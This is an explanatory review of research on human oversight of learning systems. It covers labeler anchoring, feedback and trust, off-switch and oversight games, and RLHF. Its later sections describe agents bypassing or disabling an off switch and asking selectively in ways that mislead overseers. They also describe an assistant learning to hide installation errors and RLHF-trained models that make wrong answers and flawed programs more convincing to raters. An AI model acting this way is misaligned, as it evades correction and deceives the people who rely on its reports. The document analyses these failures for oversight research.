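The explanations had a clearer benefit for trust. On average, people who saw the reasons rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 and in the late model at 2.99. Those who saw only profiles rated the two models about the same, at 3.14 and 3.00. So the explanations mostly made people more wary of the weaker early model, which is useful if they have to decide when to stop training. They did not increase trust in the late model.

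Average ratings of mental workload rose when people saw explanations, from 2.08 to 3.00 for the early model and from 2.25 to 3.14 for the late one, although the increase was significant only among people who knew something about AI. Perhaps this group examined the charts more carefully. People who said they disliked demanding thought were less satisfied when they had to read explanations.

### How a confirmed mistake becomes training data

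Suppose a model has learned from a few labels that married people who work long hours earn more than $80,000. It selects the profile of a married farmer who works 60 hours a week, predicts "above", and displays long bars for marriage and hours. The person labelling the profile knows little about farm incomes and finds the reason sensible, so they confirm the prediction, but the farmer earns less. The model now has another example of a married person with long hours and a high income, which makes the same mistake more likely. One of Ghai and colleagues' participants objected to this kind of reasoning, commenting that hours were "not so important in farming, fishing".

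A calculation with invented numbers shows how such mistakes can build up. In it, 30% of farmers like this one earn more than $80,000. The model starts with ten labels, six of which are "above", and uses the share of "above" labels as its estimate. In each round it selects 20 more farmers to be labeled, of whom 6 earn above the threshold and 14 below. People who see only the profile wrongly label 2 of those 14 as "above". People who also see the model's guess and reasons wrongly confirm 7 as "above". Both groups label the other 6 farmers correctly.

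| | "Above" labels, guess hidden | Estimate | "Above" labels, guess shown | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 of 10 | 60% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| After round 1 | 14 of 30 | 47% | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| After round 2 | 22 of 50 | 44% | 32 of 50 | 64% |

If the guess is hidden, one round of retraining changes it to "below". If it is shown, the model's confidence in its wrong guess is higher after two rounds than at the start, and its training data contains 14 new false labels. Further rounds at the same rate won't fix this, because the guess eventually changes only if people catch at least 11 of the 14 errors in each round. As the estimate moves away from 50%, active learning also starts to select more questions about other groups, so people get fewer chances to notice the problem.

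Anchoring would reduce labelers' mistakes if the model's guesses were usually right, but active learning selects the cases where those guesses are least reliable.

Ghai and colleagues did not find that anchoring harmed their models. The early models improved by 12 to 14 percentage points and the late ones hardly changed, with no significant difference between the groups. However, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a build-up of errors, because participants gave each model only 20 labels and the late model had learned from 200 correct answers instead of labels from anchored people.

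### Correcting the reasons

The case for showing explanations is stronger if people can correct them. Suppose a model is trained on two married executives who earn above an income threshold and two unmarried clerks who earn below it. Marriage and job predict income equally well in these data. If the model correctly predicts "above" for another married executive, partly because the executive is married, neither confirming that label nor adding more of the same kind will show which feature matters.

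*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed *explanatory interactive learning* to deal with such cases. Its method, CAIPI, lets a person mark a feature in the explanation as irrelevant. The program then copies the example, changes that feature but keeps the label, and adds the copies to the training data. If someone marks marriage as irrelevant for all four people above, the program can add an unmarried copy of each executive and a married copy of each clerk. Two of the four married people in the data then have high incomes and two have low ones, so marriage no longer predicts income. Job still does, because all four executives have high incomes and all four clerks have low ones. Teso and Kersting report that this kind of interaction can improve learning and change how much people trust the model.

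This is good evidence against hiding explanations from everyone who labels data. A person cannot tell from profiles alone that the model is relying on marriage, and correct guesses alone give no reason to suspect it.

The method depends on people noticing a bad reason behind a guess they accept, and Ghai and colleagues' results are less encouraging about that. Overall, their participants rated the model's reasons higher when its guess was correct than when it was wrong (p < 0.01). Among guesses that people had rejected, there was weak evidence that they rated the reasons higher for guesses they should have accepted (p = 0.10). Among guesses that people had accepted, their ratings did not distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, so the ratings would not have revealed the errors that anchoring produces.

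People also wanted to make corrections that CAIPI can't use. The group that saw explanations made 258 comments. In 81 of them, participants asked for a feature to have more or less weight, while in only 28 they asked to remove a feature, reverse its effect or add a new one. Some participants kept commenting on the same feature across profiles, apparently trying to adjust it. The model learned only from their labels, so these comments had no effect.

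Even a correction that the model can use may be mistaken. Marital status may help predict income in census data even though it seems a poor reason for a prediction, and removing it would then make the model less accurate. Some participants objected to the use of gender, and they may have thought it unfair whether or not it was informative. Ghai and colleagues also warn that when people focus on correcting a few features, the model often fits those cases too closely and does worse on new ones.

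Active learning can also keep people from seeing the explanations that need correcting. It tends to select examples the model is uncertain about, so it may never select one where the model is confident for a bad reason. People would have to choose some of the examples themselves to find these errors.

### What correcting a system does to trust in it

Correcting a model may also change what people think of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to review boxes drawn around faces in photographs. The participants believed a program had drawn the boxes, but the researchers had drawn them. Everyone saw 90 images in three rounds, with 18 mistakes in total. For some people the supposed program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, for others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest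 it stayed at 80%.

About half of the participants only marked each image right or wrong. The others also deleted bad boxes and drew missing ones, and were told in the instructions that the program would learn from their corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause made this claim more believable.

The people who corrected the boxes thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less than those who only judged it (p < 0.01 for both). The effect did not depend on whether the program improved after their corrections, though the researchers had expected improvement to increase trust. The researchers suggest that fixing a mistake takes time and effort, which makes the mistake easier to remember.

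The two groups differed in both what they did and what they believed about the program. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these differences in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. They combined data from two of the original groups with data from two new ones, 107 people in total, and kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Telling people that the program was learning made no significant difference.

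Correcting the boxes had less effect than in the 2020 experiment. People who corrected them were more likely to say that the program had got worse over time (p < 0.05), but the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance and the difference in trust was not significant. The abstract nevertheless reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and estimated accuracy. The 2020 experiment supports that claim, but this one doesn't confirm it and wasn't an independent test, because it reused some of the earlier data.

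The 2026 article also describes two experiments with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice, and some participants could replace them with their own. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy among either the 144 online workers or the 94 students. But in both experiments, people thought the program became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at about 80%. In the face experiment with constant accuracy, people had thought accuracy declined.

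Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people felt they were fixing obvious faults in the face detector, whereas choosing important words was partly a matter of opinion. They also suggest that people gradually came to accept the text program's reasoning, which would be a slower form of anchoring. The experiments can't establish this, because the tasks differed in many ways and every participant in the text experiments saw the highlighted words, so there was no comparison group without explanations.

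A lower opinion of a system can sometimes help oversight, because someone who remembers its mistakes may check it more carefully. They may also stop using a system that would have helped them. Ignoring people's corrections seems to have fewer advantages. Honeycutt and colleagues describe earlier research by Stumpf and others in which people who felt that a system had ignored their feedback were more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any. An interface that shows its reasons but does nothing with people's objections may frustrate them in the same way.

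### When people learn the model's bias

In the income example, each mistake began with a guess that somebody saw while labelling that profile. A biased model can also influence judgements that people make before they see its answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reported a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

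The researchers trained a neural network on these answers. On 300 new sets, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. A network trained on the correct answers was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias, so the task itself didn't cause the bias.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. To test this, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it gave that answer every time. Because the labels were unrelated to the faces, this strategy matched them best. Always answering "more sad" is right 53% of the time, while giving that answer at random in 53% of cases is right only 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 50.2% of the time. When the researchers instead took accurate labels and changed just enough of them to create the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

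Active learning may create similar conditions, because it collects labels for difficult cases. Ghai and colleagues' participants correctly labelled only 54–59% of the cases selected by the late-stage model, compared with 63% for the people judging faces. If anchoring biased such noisy labels consistently in one direction, a model could amplify the bias. Nobody has shown this for the income task, which used a much simpler model.

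A new group of people then worked with the biased network. They first judged sets of faces without help and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, for 300 more sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change theirs. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed.

Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the answers people gave before seeing the network's, 56.3% of which were "more sad" overall. This share rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, so people were learning the bias and applying it to new faces. This didn't happen when they saw other people's answers instead. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, the bias grew, but by less.

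People made all of these judgements while working with the network. The results show that its influence carried over from one set of faces to the next within a session, but not how long the influence lasts after the network is gone. The researchers call the process a feedback loop, but they did not train another network on the new answers in this experiment. Those answers probably would have made the next network more biased.

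The network gave no reasons for its answers, so people can pick up a model's bias even without an explanation. But Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate model.

### Labelling with a language model

Many people now label text with help from a large language model, which can suggest a plausible answer for almost any example. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied online workers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material with such suggestions, and found that the suggestions anchored their answers. This is consistent with Ghai and colleagues' concern about people who are unsure of the answer. The 2025 study does not show whether experts would be less affected. Ghai and colleagues' results suggest they might be, but the better participants in their study were ordinary people who had done well on 20 practice questions.

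Anchoring is harder to detect when the task is a matter of opinion. An income label can be checked against the facts, but when a suggestion changes how someone interprets an ambiguous remark, there is no correct answer to compare the label with. The label may still be recorded as an independent human judgement. Researchers who use such labels to test a similar language model will then overestimate how well it agrees with people, and the same problem could affect the ratings companies use to train these models.

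*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that tried to avoid anchoring by showing annotators the language model's labels only after they had made their own judgements. The labels then served as a second check and revealed some things the annotators had missed. For instance, the model correctly labelled an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. The project treated anchoring as a known risk and did not measure whether this order reduced it.

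When people label an example before seeing the model's suggestion, the suggestion can't affect their initial label for it. It may still affect their initial labels for later examples. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered before they saw the network's response, and their initial answers still became more biased as the session went on.

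## When an agent should ask and when a person should overrule it

People who label data can contradict a model's guess before anything happens, but an agent that acts in the world might go ahead without consulting anyone. Several formal models describe when such an agent does better by letting a person overrule it. In some of these models, the agent's request for a decision is also a self-report.

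### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that can act at once without consulting a person, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, who knows this value, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise *U* but knows only how likely each value of *U* is.

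Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because a rational person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The advantage over acting is 4, the expected loss that the person prevents. The advantage over switching off is 6, the expected benefit that the person allows. With a rational person, neither advantage can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, waiting would still be better than acting, but only by 0.1.

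Waiting is better than acting only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If lightning disabled the waiting robot 40% of the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act. An agent that is certain of its goal also gains nothing by waiting, because it can't learn anything from the person's decision.

Designers should make a robot no more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from, because it can't tell which one to propose. They also note that the person is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn the person's preferences in some other way, it might do better to disable the off switch, learn those preferences and then decide for itself.

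### When the agent has private information

The person in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side information that the other lacks, but kept the shared payoff and the rational person. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that could delete a person's unwanted files. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0 of the operating system, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The person knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

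| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So in the best arrangement, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, even though they both want the same thing.

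Giving the person more information doesn't necessarily make the assistant ask more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the assistant should run one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

Another remedy is to let the assistant share what it knows. In the first example, if it can label the code as legacy or modern, the person can approve exactly the right cases. The assistant can then always ask, and the payoff reaches (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff, since the two sides can ignore them. But when there are too few messages to convey everything the assistant knows, adding one can make it ask less often.

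They show this with a game in which the assistant knows which of three jobs it has to do and the person knows which of four conditions applies. The game has an adjustable probability, and in the table's version jobs A1 and A2 each come up 25% of the time and A3 50%. The four conditions are equally likely.

| Condition | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| B2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
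| B3 | −40 | −40 | +2 |
| B4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

Without labels, the assistant should always ask, and the person should approve only in condition B4, for an average payoff of 7.5. Suppose the assistant can attach one of two labels to each request. Both labels are needed to tell A1 from A2, because approving the wrong one can lose 40, so A3 has no label of its own. Garber and colleagues conclude that the assistant should do A3 without asking, which raises the average payoff to 9.75. With three labels, it could identify every job and go back to always asking.

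This example has a gap. The assistant can also achieve 9.75 by always asking and giving A2 and A3 the same label, so the printed payoffs don't show that it has to ask less. Changing the payoff for A3 in condition B3 from +2 to +3 fixes this. With two labels, doing A3 without asking is then worth 9.875, compared with 9.75 for always asking. Without labels, always asking is still best. The general claim therefore still holds, and a designer who adds a few status labels to an agent's requests can't assume that the agent will consult people more.

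Even if asking less raises the shared payoff, Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff can still be a concern, because the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

### What a request reveals

If an assistant asks only about modern code, the person can infer from a question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication. In the notation H(s,a,π,m), the request is a message *m*, and its meaning depends on when the agent tends to ask.

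Suppose 20% of an agent's proposed actions are bad, and it asks about 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an action is bad once the agent has asked about it:

P(bad | request) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

The table compares this agent with two that ask more often, over 1,000 actions each.

| What the agent asks about | Requests | Chance of a bad action after a request | Chance of a bad action without a request |
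|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of bad actions, 10% of good ones | 260 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 90% of bad actions, 50% of good ones | 580 | 31% | 4.8% |
| Every action | 1,000 | 20% | – |

An agent that always asks gives the person every opportunity to intervene, but its requests don't help the person decide when to do so. The person's estimate of the chance that an action is bad stays at 20%. When an agent asks selectively, the person also learns from its silence, because an action it takes without asking is much less likely to be bad than the average action.

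All three agents could use the same words in their requests. To interpret a request, the person therefore has to know how often the agent asks about good actions and how often it asks about bad ones, and they can't learn that from a single request.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, a trained agent proposes an action, and a control layer chooses whether to "play" (carry it out) or "ask". At the same moment, the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees, so safety depends on the agent asking at the right times.

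The main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting without asking in some situation, while the person's behaviour stays the same. If the switch doesn't lower the agent's expected reward, it can't lower the person's expected reward either. The proof requires that a single shared function capture how each side's choices affect its own reward, and that the person get no separate benefit from receiving requests.

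The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then close to trivial, because anything that raises the agent's reward raises the person's by definition. Most of the difficulty is in building an agent that really has that reward.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a grid world, where they put lava on a route the agent had already learned. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated person could recognise moves into lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent by picking a random safe move. As both sides learned, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and each side intervened on about 28% of steps. In a second test, a language model played the person in simulated tasks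 such as granting guests access to a smart lock. Neither test shows how real people would respond to the requests.

Both sides of that game have the same information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends that game by giving each side private knowledge. In a contextual bandit, every round brings a new situation that earlier actions did not affect, which makes the mathematics easier.

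In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The robot can sense whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the human operator can't. Only the operator knows how she weighs speed against accidents. The retrieval is worth +430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is faulty. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is faulty. Asking reduces the value of the outcome by 100, and overseeing doesn't reduce it.

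Suppose the bracket is faulty, but the operator treats a request as routine and learns nothing from it. She expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking would lose 100 without changing her decision. The robot does better not to ask, and it probably brings down the load.

The result is different if both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is faulty. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a fault from 30% to 100%, and she stops the retrieval. The robot assigns a 50% chance to working with an operator like this one and a 50% chance to working with one who would accept the retrieval either way. Asking about a faulty bracket therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average.

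Tong derives two thresholds for this kind of case:

- If both sides understand what a request means, the robot should ask about a faulty bracket when the chance that the operator would want to stop it is above 100/840, or about 12%. The threshold doesn't depend on how common faulty brackets are, because the request removes all doubt about this one.
- If the operator ignores what a request reveals, she oversees only when her own estimate of a fault is above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%.

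At 30%, the operator is just below the second threshold. The robot has information that could prevent the accident and can ask for help, but the accident happens because its request doesn't change what the operator does.

The request could raise the operator's estimate from 30% to 34% without being perfectly reliable. By Bayes' rule, the robot would only have to be about 1.2 times as likely to ask about a faulty bracket as about a sound one. But a robot no more selective than this would also lead her to stop many safe retrievals, so greater selectivity would still be useful.

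These thresholds apply to a single round with a shared reward. There are only two types of operator and two states of the bracket, the operator's type is independent of the bracket's state, and the operator can only approve the action or stop it. Tong also considers repeated rounds in which the hidden fault persists. A faulty bracket causes a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time and a sound one never does, so the operator might learn of the fault, but only after an accident.

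Alternatively, the robot could keep asking even though she ignores the current request. This can be better than never asking if she takes the request into account from the next round onward. The required probability that she would want to stop the action is then slightly higher, at 12% divided by γ, the weight on each round relative to the one before. Tong compares this strategy only with never asking, and the best strategy over many rounds is unknown.

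### People who make mistakes

A rational person always makes the right decision in the off-switch game. Suppose instead that the person in the +10 or −10 example gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is better than the 2 from acting. Waiting stops being better once the person's error rate reaches 40%, which is the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it will bypass anyone who makes mistakes more than 5% of the time.

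An agent should sometimes act without letting a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident robot will act when it should have asked. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and no action 0. The action has a 40% chance of being bad, but the robot puts this at 5%, and the person makes mistakes 10% of the time. The robot will act at once, which is worth 2 on average, when waiting for the person's decision would have been worth 5.

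*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar objection from Carey, that a robot with wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In this model, an uncertain agent still gains by consulting a fairly reliable person, but waiting can be worse than acting.

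### Agents with other aims

The off-switch result can still hold when the robot's aims differ slightly from the person's. Suppose the robot in the same example also receives a bonus whenever the action goes ahead, whatever the action is worth to the person. With a bonus of 5, acting is worth 2 + 5 = 7 to the robot and waiting is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, so it still waits. If the bonus is above 10, even the bad outcome is worth more to the robot than switching off, so it bypasses the person.

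Overman and Bayati prove that in their repeated game, if each side's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ at every step, an agent that gains by switching to playing can lower the person's expected reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.1 per step permits a loss of 40, nearly as large as the penalty for entering lava. This is the worst case, and the agent still learned to avoid the lava when the researchers gave the two sides different costs. But the limit grows as γ approaches 1, so it guarantees little for long tasks.

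*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead adapts Garber and colleagues' game and specifies rewards that are sufficient to make an agent accept correction. It defines a working off switch as one that shuts the agent down if the agent waits and the person chooses "off". The guarantee that the agent will accept correction doesn't apply if training produces an agent with different rewards.

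### Requests that mislead or tire people

If the agent and the person share a payoff and the person reasons perfectly, the agent gains nothing by misleading them. Honesty therefore need not be assumed separately in these games, but the agent can have a reason to mislead when those conditions don't hold.

Even when a person and an assistant share the same aims, giving the person more information can make the outcome worse. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the person infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. When she can see more detail, she refuses a kind of action that is bad on average, even though the assistant could have limited its requests to the cases where it was good. The payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An assistant that could choose what she sees would therefore have an incentive to withhold information for her own benefit.

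If the aims differ as well, the agent's asking habits may be misleading. Training might reward an agent for finishing quickly or winning approval, for example. Suppose a person believes that the agent asks about 90% of bad actions, as in the first row of the table, and 10% of good ones, but it really asks about only 30% of the bad ones. The person thinks that an action taken without a request has a 2.7% chance of being bad, but the true figure is 16%, or 140 of the 860 such actions. The person is applying Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong numbers, and will not discover this without checking some of the actions that the agent didn't ask about.

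The off-switch games also assume no penalty for requests, and Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results depend on this. Tong's game penalizes each request but assumes the reviewer gives the hundredth as much attention as the first, whereas real reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that safety is highest when the agent doesn't ask about every action.

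If the person catches 95% of the 180 bad actions in the selective agent's 260 requests, 9 get through. So do the 20 that the agent never asked about, for a total of 29. With an agent that asks about all 1,000 actions, the person has to catch at least 171 of the 200 bad ones, or 85.5%, to do as well. If fatigue pushes the person's accuracy below that, asking about everything lets more bad actions through than asking selectively.

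## Language models trained on human approval

In the oversight games, an agent's action and its request are separate, so a designer can change one without touching the other. A language model produces only text. When it answers a question, the text is the work, and it is also most of what a person has to judge the work by. Developers train these models partly on such judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

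1. People compare outputs. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score, until its scores predict the raters' choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces answers with high scores.

In step 2, developers commonly assume that raters choose according to a formula like the one the scouts used to predict their commander's answers:

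P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

With β = 1 and scores of 2 and 1, a rater prefers A 73% of the time. If the real raters chose A 90% of the time, training would widen the gap between the scores to about 2.2.

The reward model serves the same purpose as Ĥ in TAMER. But the Tetris graphs were separate from the agent's moves, whereas in RLHF the action *a* and the message *m* in H(s,a,π,m) are the same text. If raters prefer answers that mention checking a source, training makes the sentence "I checked this against the source" more likely, whether or not any check took place. A better answer would also raise the score, so training may improve the answer, the impression it makes, or both.

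### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when the impression wins. Their rater doesn't see everything an agent did. The agent might run hundreds of commands on a computer, for example, while the rater reads only a log. From the log *o*, the rater forms a belief B(s|o) about how likely each possible sequence of events *s* is. If G(s) is the true value of a sequence, the log looks this good to the rater:

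apparent value of o = sum over all s of B(s|o) × G(s)

Standard RLHF treats the apparent value as the true value. With enough comparisons, it therefore favours whichever policy looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent's policy looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates it by more on average.
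- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the agent's policy by less on average, but its true value is lower. The agent has spent effort on looking good that it should have spent on the task.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. A student who spends the whole hour on details leaves the advisor better informed but gets less out of the meeting.

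Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where the same events always produce the same log. If RLHF ranks a suboptimal policy above an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of these two failures. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install some graphics software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth +6, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the error appears in the log and −6 if it doesn't, because the user won't know that something needs fixing. The log is empty if the assistant skips the installation or if it fails and hides the error. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so the rater values it at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6, compared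 with −4 for a log that shows the error.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on these ratings produces an assistant that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious rater would remove this incentive. If the rater thought that more than two-thirds of empty logs came from hidden failures, an empty log would look worse than an error message.

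But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should skip it. A rater who thinks there is a 90% chance that an empty log hides a failure values that log at −5.4. An open attempt has an expected value of 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = −3, which is higher. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation it should have skipped, because the attempt leaves evidence in the log.

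### When modelling the rater's view helps

A developer who knew what the rater could see, and what the rater would believe after seeing it, could take this into account when training the reward model. The developer would look for values of G that, averaged over the rater's beliefs, explain the ratings. This recovers the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, if and only if

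ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The set im Γ contains every pattern of values that can result from adding up the rewards of the states in a sequence. The set ker B contains every change to those values that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the log contains. If a nonzero change belongs to both sets, the rater would give the same ratings with or without it, so the learner cannot determine which values are right, however much data it has.

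The installation example fails this condition. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely and values the log at 6. That rating is consistent with both kinds of success being worth 6, but also with success being worth 2 when errors are showing and 10 when they are suppressed. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would calculate an expected value of −1 for working openly and 2 for hiding errors, so it would still learn to hide them, even with a perfect model of the rater.

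In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the log shows nothing after a successful installation unless the assistant asks for a long, detailed record, which the person dislikes. The rater can't tell a success that leaves no record from a skipped installation, but the ratings still determine the values unambiguously, because the value of a sequence has to be the sum of its states' rewards.

The researchers tried both methods on four simulated cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the method that modelled the rater's view found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings had left the values ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Finding out what raters believe is a harder problem, because beliefs differ between people and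 nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer.

A rater who knew the agent's exact policy, the π in H(s,a,π,m), and reasoned perfectly would rate it correctly on average without seeing any log. Real raters have to guess the policy. In Lang and colleagues' model, the agent can influence that guess only by changing what happens on the computer. They leave out agents that also describe their results to the rater, as language models do, but mention a possible example, a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing.

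### An experiment with real raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people. Their models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, so the results are mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI systems.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 raters through a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each rater could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, with the option of writing tests and running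 the program. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

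| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' mistakes, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after RLHF than before. In the first row, raters did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes in the question task both before and after RLHF. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

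Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

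### How ordinary was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and questioned whether this was ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward models in the question task saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, the reward models couldn't check whether an argument was true. The model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model can still learn to be persuasive without that information, even though it can't learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

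Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and the original set-up, and got a similar result. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then used a newer model that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but returned to the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original effect therefore seems to depend on the particular model and settings as well as on the missing text.

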